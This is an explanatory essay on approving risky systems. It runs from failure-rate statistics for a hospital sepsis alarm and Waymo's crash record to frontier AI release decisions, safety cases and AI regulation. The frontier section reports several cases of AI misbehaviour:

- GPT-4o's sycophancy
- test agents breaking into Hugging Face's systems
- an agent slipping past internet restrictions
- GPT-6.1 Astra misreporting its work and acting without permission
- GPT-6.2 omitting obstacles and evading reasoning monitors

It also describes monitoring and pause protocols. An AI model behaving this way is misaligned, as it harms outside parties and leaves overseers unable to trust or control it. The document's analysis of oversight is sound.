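If a pilot with 10,000 patients has no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. An alarm with a rate above that limit would complete such a pilot without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time, while one that harmed 1 patient in 10,000 would do so 37 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit. The true rate may be far lower, but the pilot can't show that. With one failure the limit would rise to about 4.7 in 10,000, and with two to about 6.3.

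### How fast the stages can grow

At 3 failures in 10,000, the group should expect 30 among the next 100,000 patients. In general, if the completed stage had n patients and the next has N, the expected number of failures that a clean record still allows is

N × 3/n = 3 × (N/n)

The number of failures that could still occur in the next stage depends only on the ratio of the two stages' sizes. A pilot of 100 patients followed by a stage of 1,000 also leaves room for 30 failures. A group that would accept no more than six could at most double the number of patients at each step. It would need ten steps to get from 1,000 patients to about a million, compared with three steps at tenfold growth. Pooling evidence from earlier stages helps a little, provided the alarm hasn't changed. After stages of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 patients without a failure, the group has 7,000 clean cases, so a next stage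 of 8,000 leaves room for about 3.4 failures.

These figures are upper limits that assume nobody intervenes. If the group agreed to switch the alarm off after the second failure, and staff recognised failures at once, about two patients would be harmed, whatever the size of the stage. Detecting failures quickly can therefore protect patients better than running a larger pilot.

### Patients in the same hospital

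Patients in one hospital share its staff, its habits and its way of keeping records, so they are not 10,000 separate tests. Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if patients in the same hospital are no more alike than patients in different ones, and 1 if they all have the same outcome. With m patients in each hospital, the design effect shows how many times too large the sample looks:

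design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each and a within-hospital correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or 10.99. The 10,000 patients therefore provide about as much evidence as 910 independent patients (10,000 / 10.99). This raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3 to about 33 in 10,000, so as many as 330 failures could be expected among the next 100,000 patients, instead of 30.

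A correlation of 0.01 is large when failures are rare. Suppose an alarm harms 1 per cent of patients in one hospital in every 34, perhaps because that hospital records a common drug in an unusual way, and harms no one in the others. The average failure rate is then about 3 in 10,000, and ρ is about 0.01. A group that pilots the alarm in ten hospitals picked at random has a 74 per cent chance of picking none with the problem, and so of seeing no harm. If the same failures fell on patients independently, the chance of seeing no harm would be 5 per cent.

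Extending the pilot within the same ten hospitals hardly helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 10/0.01, or 1,000. Spreading the original 10,000 patients over 100 hospitals raises the effective sample to about 5,000. A clean pilot contains no failures from which to estimate ρ. The group could estimate it from more common errors, such as missed cases, but would have to assume that serious harm clusters in the same way. The calculation also assumes that the next hospitals are like those in the pilot, and no sample size can correct for distribution shift.

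### Updates and delayed harm

The rule counts only patients scored by the current version of the alarm. If the vendor retrains the model after 8,000 of the 10,000 patients, a cautious approver has 2,000 clean cases and a limit of 15 in 10,000. The vendor could recover some of the lost evidence by running the new version on the stored records of the first 8,000 patients. That would show which scores had changed, but not how nurses would have reacted to the new scores.

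The approver should be just as careful when the update is a repair. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses with flashing red lights. It reported that a software fix had reached every affected car by November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations came after that date, and that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. To judge what that shows, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had encountered since then, because few school buses run in summer.

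Harm that appears late also shrinks the usable sample. Suppose the pilot takes in 1,000 patients a week for ten weeks, and harm can take six weeks to appear because some patients go home and come back ill. When the pilot ends, staff have watched only the first 4,000 patients for six weeks, so the limit is 7.5 in 10,000. The group can wait six more weeks before the gate or accept the weaker result.

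Delay also makes the plan to stop after the second failure less effective. If a failure takes six weeks to appear and the next stage takes in 10,000 patients a week, another 60,000 patients will have been exposed by then. At a rate of 3 in 10,000, 18 of them would be harmed. Some effects may take even longer to appear, such as resistant infections in a hospital where false alarms have led doctors to prescribe too many antibiotics.

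### What driverless cars have shown so far

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. They worked at RAND, an American research institute. People in the United States died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a car had a reliability R of 0.9999999891 for each mile. For a confidence level C, the number of miles without a death is

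n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 per cent confidence (C), the required distance (n) is 275 million miles, which matches the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would cut the distance to about 64 million miles.

All this assumes a car that never kills anyone. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence on injuries. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that accurate measurement may be impossible until very many of these cars are already on the road.

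Ten years later, there is enough driving data to check this. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
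| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

The result for serious crashes is strong. Even with three crashes on record, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.03 per million miles, roughly a seventh of the human rate. The evidence from single cities is weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, but the upper limit under the rule of three is 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate there of 0.22. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so having none would not be very surprising even if Waymo were no safer.

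Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars, none of them considered the Waymo's fault. In two, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked him into the side of a Waymo. This seems to be the Dallas death in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). It happened in August, after the mileage count ended, and outside the five areas, so dividing three deaths by 271.3 million miles would give the wrong rate. In any case, Kalra and Paddock's test requires a record with no deaths.

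Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, because dividing them would make the results less precise. The pooled results show whether the service has been safer than human drivers so far, but an approver usually has to decide about the next release. In June, Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles through the end of March, so the cars were covering about 17 million a month. If every car ran the same release for a month without a death, the limit for that release would still be about 16 times the human death rate. Waymo says it approves each release on other grounds, including a safety case, which is a structured argument that the car is safe enough.

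An outside study supports the main result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The reduction in all crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had just begun driving, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

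The researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and they kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes. They found 50 such crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but couldn't calculate crash rates because neither company publishes its mileage. An approver who wants to use the rule of three therefore has to require the developer to report miles as well as crashes.

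Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it had driven little. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. These were not three independent failures, since the cars met the same closure. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already taken corrective action after similar incidents in May. On 11 November, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo's good record on city streets still stands, but that record doesn't show how safely its cars drive on freeways.

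### Very low failure rates

Matching human drivers is a fairly modest standard. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgement that people will tolerate only a hundredth of the risk of death from a self-driving car that they tolerate from a human driver. If that were the target, the required distance would rise from 275 million miles to 27.5 billion, which would take about 135 years at Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026.

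Aircraft engineers work with even stricter targets, such as Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this target would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand test rigs running together would need 342 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

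Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight software in the early 1990s. They also argued that combining separately tested programs would not reduce the testing needed. Suppose an engineer builds two programs, tests each until it seems to fail no more than once in about 32,000 hours, and multiplies the two rates to get one in a billion. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do at such low rates would take as much testing as demonstrating the one-in-a-billion rate directly.

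At about the same time, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini found that someone who starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and then sees it run without failure, should give it roughly an even chance of running without failure for as long again. After a pilot of 10,000 patients with no failures, such a person should expect a 50 per cent chance of no failures in the next 10,000 patients, and about a 9 per cent chance of none in the next 100,000. Anyone who wants to be much more confident needs evidence from outside the pilot.

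### Starting with other evidence

The vendor's design work, laboratory tests and experience with similar products may all give reasons to expect a low failure rate. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this expectation as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the pilot, and updates it with the results. Few people can honestly give a probability for every possible rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues helped to develop, the assessor states only one belief, and the method fills in the rest of the prior in the least favourable way.

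Suppose the hospital group wants 95 per cent confidence that the alarm harms no more than 1 patient in 10,000 (p). Before the pilot, it is 80 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 (q). In the least favourable case, the whole 80 per cent sits exactly at q and the other 20 per cent sits just above p, where a clean pilot has most trouble ruling it out. After n clean patients,

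odds after = odds before × e^(n(p − q))

The odds have to rise from 4 to 1 (80 per cent) to 19 to 1 (95 per cent), a factor of 4.75. That takes ln 4.75 / 0.00009, or about 17,300 clean patients. The rule of three would require 30,000.

| Confidence before the pilot that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean patients needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

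The table also shows the main objection to this method: the result depends mostly on the prior. Raising the prior from 80 to 90 per cent cuts the pilot by 9,000 patients, and few committees could say which of the two they believed. A vendor who persuades the group to start at 95 per cent needs no pilot. Past products can't easily settle the choice of prior either, because showing that just one of them had met the lower rate would take about 300,000 patients without an event.

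Supporters can reply that approvers rely on prior beliefs anyway, and that a stated number is easier to challenge than a remark that the tests looked good. This is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't establish what the prior should be. Bloomfield and Rushby have a low opinion of testing a learned component from outside, which suggests that the model alone would rarely justify a prior of 90 per cent. A safeguard around the model, such as a rule that nurses carry out every routine check whatever the score, would be a better reason for optimism than the vendor's accuracy figures. The group would still have to confirm that nurses follow the rule on a busy night, which it could do by checking a few weeks of records.

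## Release decisions at frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, learn much less from counting outcomes than a hospital group does when it evaluates a sepsis alarm, because the harms that worry them most are very rare and very large. A model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. By the rule of three, after a million conversations without such a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as three per million at 95% confidence, and even one disaster would be too many. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore first assess what a model can do. If tests reveal a dangerous ability, the company is supposed to add safeguards before more people can use the model. The company usually runs the tests, chooses the safeguards and makes the release decision itself.

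### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could make an existing route to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open a new one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

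OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. Because "sufficiently" has no numerical definition, the leaders decide how much risk is acceptable, although they also want to sell the model.

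According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

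Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy matched each level of capability with safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put them in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals, along with Risk Reports on its models. Outside reviewers examine some of these reports.

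The change was controversial. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a person who led the drafting takes responsibility for it. The post acknowledges that Anthropic had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast", and argues that some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work. The main argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and the company loses its influence over how they behave. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders regard the change as a broken promise, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

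The critics have a good point about reliance. A promise to pause is useful to outsiders mainly when pausing is expensive, which is also when a company has most reason to rewrite the promise. The new condition is also hard to check, because Anthropic judges whether it is ahead. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework similarly lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI discloses the change publicly.

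| | OpenAI | Anthropic since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document for a decision | Assessment against the High and Critical thresholds | Risk Report |
| If safeguards fall short | No deployment at High, and no unprotected development at Critical | A pause depends partly on Anthropic's lead over competitors |
| Oversight | Safety committee of the board | Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside reviewers |

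The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave it the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was current by July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic has since slowed down, though no rule clearly required it to. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first phase of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Dropping the promise therefore did not rule out pausing. But OpenAI had also paused training, which made the delay less of a competitive disadvantage than if every rival had kept training.

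### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's thresholds measure ability, so they would not have caught the fault in an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

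OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small share of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. It released the update based on the test results and user response despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

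The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because people tend to enjoy flattery and a sycophantic model can score well by flattering them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. Training and the release check therefore both depended on whether users liked the answers. This led to a common-cause failure, in which the same weakness affected both the product and its test.

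OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, but it concluded that no launch is really small. This conclusion is consistent with the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, in which narrow training changed a model's behaviour widely.

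### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

GPT-4o reached a release gate, the approval step between development and release, but AI systems can also cause harm before that point. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) could find and exploit security flaws. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Hugging Face was neither a customer nor a participant in the test. OpenAI had not released the agents for this work, so a release gate could not have protected Hugging Face.

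OpenAI says that later testing suggests the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, customers were using a better-protected system than the one in the laboratory. Testers often switch safeguards off to find out everything a model can do, so a model may be at its most dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. Such tests need containment, just as a structural laboratory that loads beams until they break needs a test rig that keeps the pieces inside.

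The Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. Astra, the first to receive it, was not involved in the break-in. Approval therefore has to begin earlier. Before a risky test or training run, someone with the power to refuse should check which outside systems the model could reach and who would stop it outside working hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable, and calls for safeguards at every stage of training.

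Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped research work in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. The company then reopened a more restricted route and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Automated monitors now track the models' internal activity and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff are then supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore work continuously for up to an hour before the pause, which is long enough to do a lot.

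Monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and a full review of every small experiment would nearly halt research. As a compromise, OpenAI required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol are trained or evaluated with tools, and whenever Astra is used with tools. This seems a sensible threshold, because a model without tools has few ways to reach anyone else's computers.

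In September, after a first round of repairs, an agent on a training task got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training had only recently resumed by mid-November, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* presented separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, so the company now treats use by its own staff as a distinct stage.

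### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

OpenAI was still dealing with the break-in when it found that Astra might be its most dangerous model yet. The company published most of its decisions, so outsiders can follow the model from one stage to the next.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, slows development and pauses internal work that falls below stricter security requirements |
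| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts that run under new security requirements |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Begins the release, with advanced cyber functions reserved for a small group of testers |
| 28 September | Announces that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
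| 5 November | Gives GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers |
| 17 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, given early results and expert opinion, it could not rule out a Critical rating for its Astra model. It then acted as if the rating applied, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is a useful rule because testers can easily miss an ability if they give the model the wrong tools or too little time, so doubt should count against release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was also rewriting its safety framework, so it was changing the rules while using them.

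By 1 September, OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence that Astra was safe enough. One concerned misuse. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

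1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or about six in ten. Real attempts are not independent, and the test prompts may be harder or easier than what attackers use. Still, refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker, which is why OpenAI also uses automated filters and watches high-risk accounts.

The other evidence concerned the model acting on its own. OpenAI built tests, inspired by the Hugging Face incident, that gave an agent a very hard task and the opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests in which it had been told to develop exploits and had no production safeguards, while Astra never tried. By the rule of three, 100 such tests without an attempt would put the upper limit on Astra's rate of attempts at 3 per cent. That limit would apply outside the tests only if Astra behaves the same way there, which it may not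 do if it recognises when it is being tested.

OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions first, then extended it to a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might mistakenly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes the same approach in November for a specialised model, which OpenAI offered to select customers before all approved ones. Limiting access by identity makes sense because a tool that helps a hospital's security team find flaws could also help a criminal. But vetting customers does not stop a model from overstepping an honest customer's instructions.

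That second problem stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision a normal part of business, since users would not have liked the model.

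That gate blocked a release because of a behavioural fault like GPT-4o's. The decision to release GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with a model), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI released externally that reached High for self-improvement.

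OpenAI deserves credit for publishing unflattering results. But honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed, and GPT-6.2 did worse in one part of it. Without a pass mark fixed in advance, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard that GPT-6.1 failed.

### Safety cases

A safety case, like the one Waymo uses when it approves a release, makes the reasoning behind a release decision explicit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case has to be defensible and covers deployment only in a given context. The developer starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence a reviewer can examine.

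For Astra, the main claim might be that releasing the model to a stated group of users will not lead to severe cyber harm. It would depend on three supporting claims: that attackers can't get forbidden help, that the model will not attack anyone unprompted, and that monitors will stop it in time if either of those claims is wrong. The 91.5 per cent refusal rate is evidence for the first of these, and the tests without an attack are evidence for the second. A reviewer could then ask what connects the evidence to each claim, which is easy to overlook in a list of scores. For example, good behaviour in a test supports the second claim only if the developer can show that the model would behave the same way when it did not suspect it was being tested.

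*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. On 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The company calls full safety cases a "north star" because it doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

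The documentation would cover how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors the model during the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. OpenAI would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. It would also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and block further training if set limits were exceeded. The automated graders that assign rewards would not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real plans. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company.

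OpenAI's approval process for training runs is unusually strict for an internal one. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes how it works. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge is personally responsible for the case and for the response to any incident. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically, and a newly found flaw that might undermine the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally when it published them.

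### The Nimrod objection

Safety cases have failed badly before. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier, but missed the danger, which a careful safety case would have exposed.

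*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a way to document this belief, so they had little reason to look for evidence against it. BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and a further 30 per cent unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. An independent adviser approved the work without checking it properly. As with the Hyatt walkways, several organisations relied on an analysis that nobody had completed.

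Haddon-Cave complained more broadly that safety cases had become long, obscure documents that companies outsourced and then left unused. He wanted to keep them but rename them "risk cases", to discourage people from starting with the conclusion that the equipment is safe. He also asked for them to be short and written by people who know the equipment.

OpenAI's proposal answers part of this objection. It assigns one person to look for danger and write the dissenting report, and its plan to pause when new flaws appear should keep the case up to date. The training team also knows its own model better than a contractor would. The proposal's weak point is independence, because the author of the dissenting report and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI, and they may all believe that the previous model turned out fine. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check the documents, but an auditor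 who found a problem could only report it. A published example of a run that a dissenting report had stopped or changed would be a good early sign.

### What California and New York require

The first American state laws on frontier models require companies to publish and follow their own safety plans. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that made it similar to California's law. Both focus on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

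| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | Much the same |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Public body | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
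| Permission before release | None | None |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessment of such risks. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, and it may not punish employees who raise serious safety concerns.

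The law's most useful feature is that a company can be fined for breaking its own framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although the company still writes the promise and can change it. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment shows how much the freedom to change a framework matters. OpenAI keeps a separate document for these duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

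SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. It covers loss of control over a model only if this causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that physically hurt nobody might fall outside both categories. A simpler rule would require developers to report any case in which a model under test gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems.

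New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, so neither state sets its own safety condition for release.

### A government licence before release

Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models. By December 2026 his position was less definite. According to InfoCom, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold. They did not specify who would enforce this or what governments would do. The proposal appeared a few hours after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws on the pace of development.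 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports.

The first argument for a licence is that AI developers can put outsiders at risk. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, just as a passer-by has no say in how an engineer designs a balcony, and governments license engineers and require building permits partly for that reason. A licence would also address Anthropic's stated reason for dropping the pause, because a careful company would not fall behind its competitors by waiting if they all needed permission. OpenAI makes the same argument for shared standards, but a standard that companies can abandon when it becomes burdensome gives weaker protection than a licence.

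Opponents doubt that a regulator could tell which models need a licence. OpenAI suggests basing thresholds on perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's own figures. A threshold based on computing power is easier to check, but developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing.

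In their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the cost of training falls too quickly for a government to restrict who builds powerful models, and that licensing would leave a few large companies in control of AI. If most businesses then relied on the same few models, they would all be exposed to the same faults. A national licence also would not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that anyone can download.

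Slow approval would be a problem too, as it is at England's gateways. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 11 weeks after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and plans for a new tower in England wait almost twice that long for approval. An overworked regulator would also probably depend on the developer's own evidence, as California's regulator does.

These objections are strong against licensing every general-purpose model, but weaker against licensing only the few that reach a level like Critical. OpenAI released four of those between September and November, all closely related, and a small expert agency could examine that many. It could approve a plan for routine updates in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, and spend its time on larger changes. Foreign and downloadable models would remain a gap, but that is a poor reason to leave decisions about the most capable American models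 to their makers alone. The licence would also have to apply before the riskiest training and testing begins, since a permit for release would have come too late for Hugging Face.

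## What developers and suppliers answer for

Where the law requires a release permit, a developer needs one before putting a system into use. If the system then injures someone, other rules determine whether the developer owes compensation. In the EU, authorities can fine developers who fail to meet their obligations under the AI Act, but the Act doesn't give injured people a right to damages. That right comes mainly from product liability law, which the EU has rewritten to cover software.

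### The developer's duties under the AI Act

The developer of a system that is high-risk in the Act's narrower sense must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, check that the training and test data suit its purpose, and keep technical documentation. The system must record events automatically and allow people to oversee it. The developer must give operators instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it may fail. After the sale, the developer must monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A large company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

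Most of these duties concern how the developer works. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum share of cases that a sepsis alarm must catch, so the vendor picks a figure and declares it in the instructions.

Under Article 25, another company can become the legal provider of a system it did not create.

| What the company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market | A hospital software firm sells the vendor's sepsis alarm as its own |
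| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The hospital group retrains the adult alarm for use on children |
| Gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk | A hospital uses a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients staff see first |
| Sells a product under its own name with an AI safety component inside | A machine maker builds in a bought-in system that stops the blade when a hand comes near |

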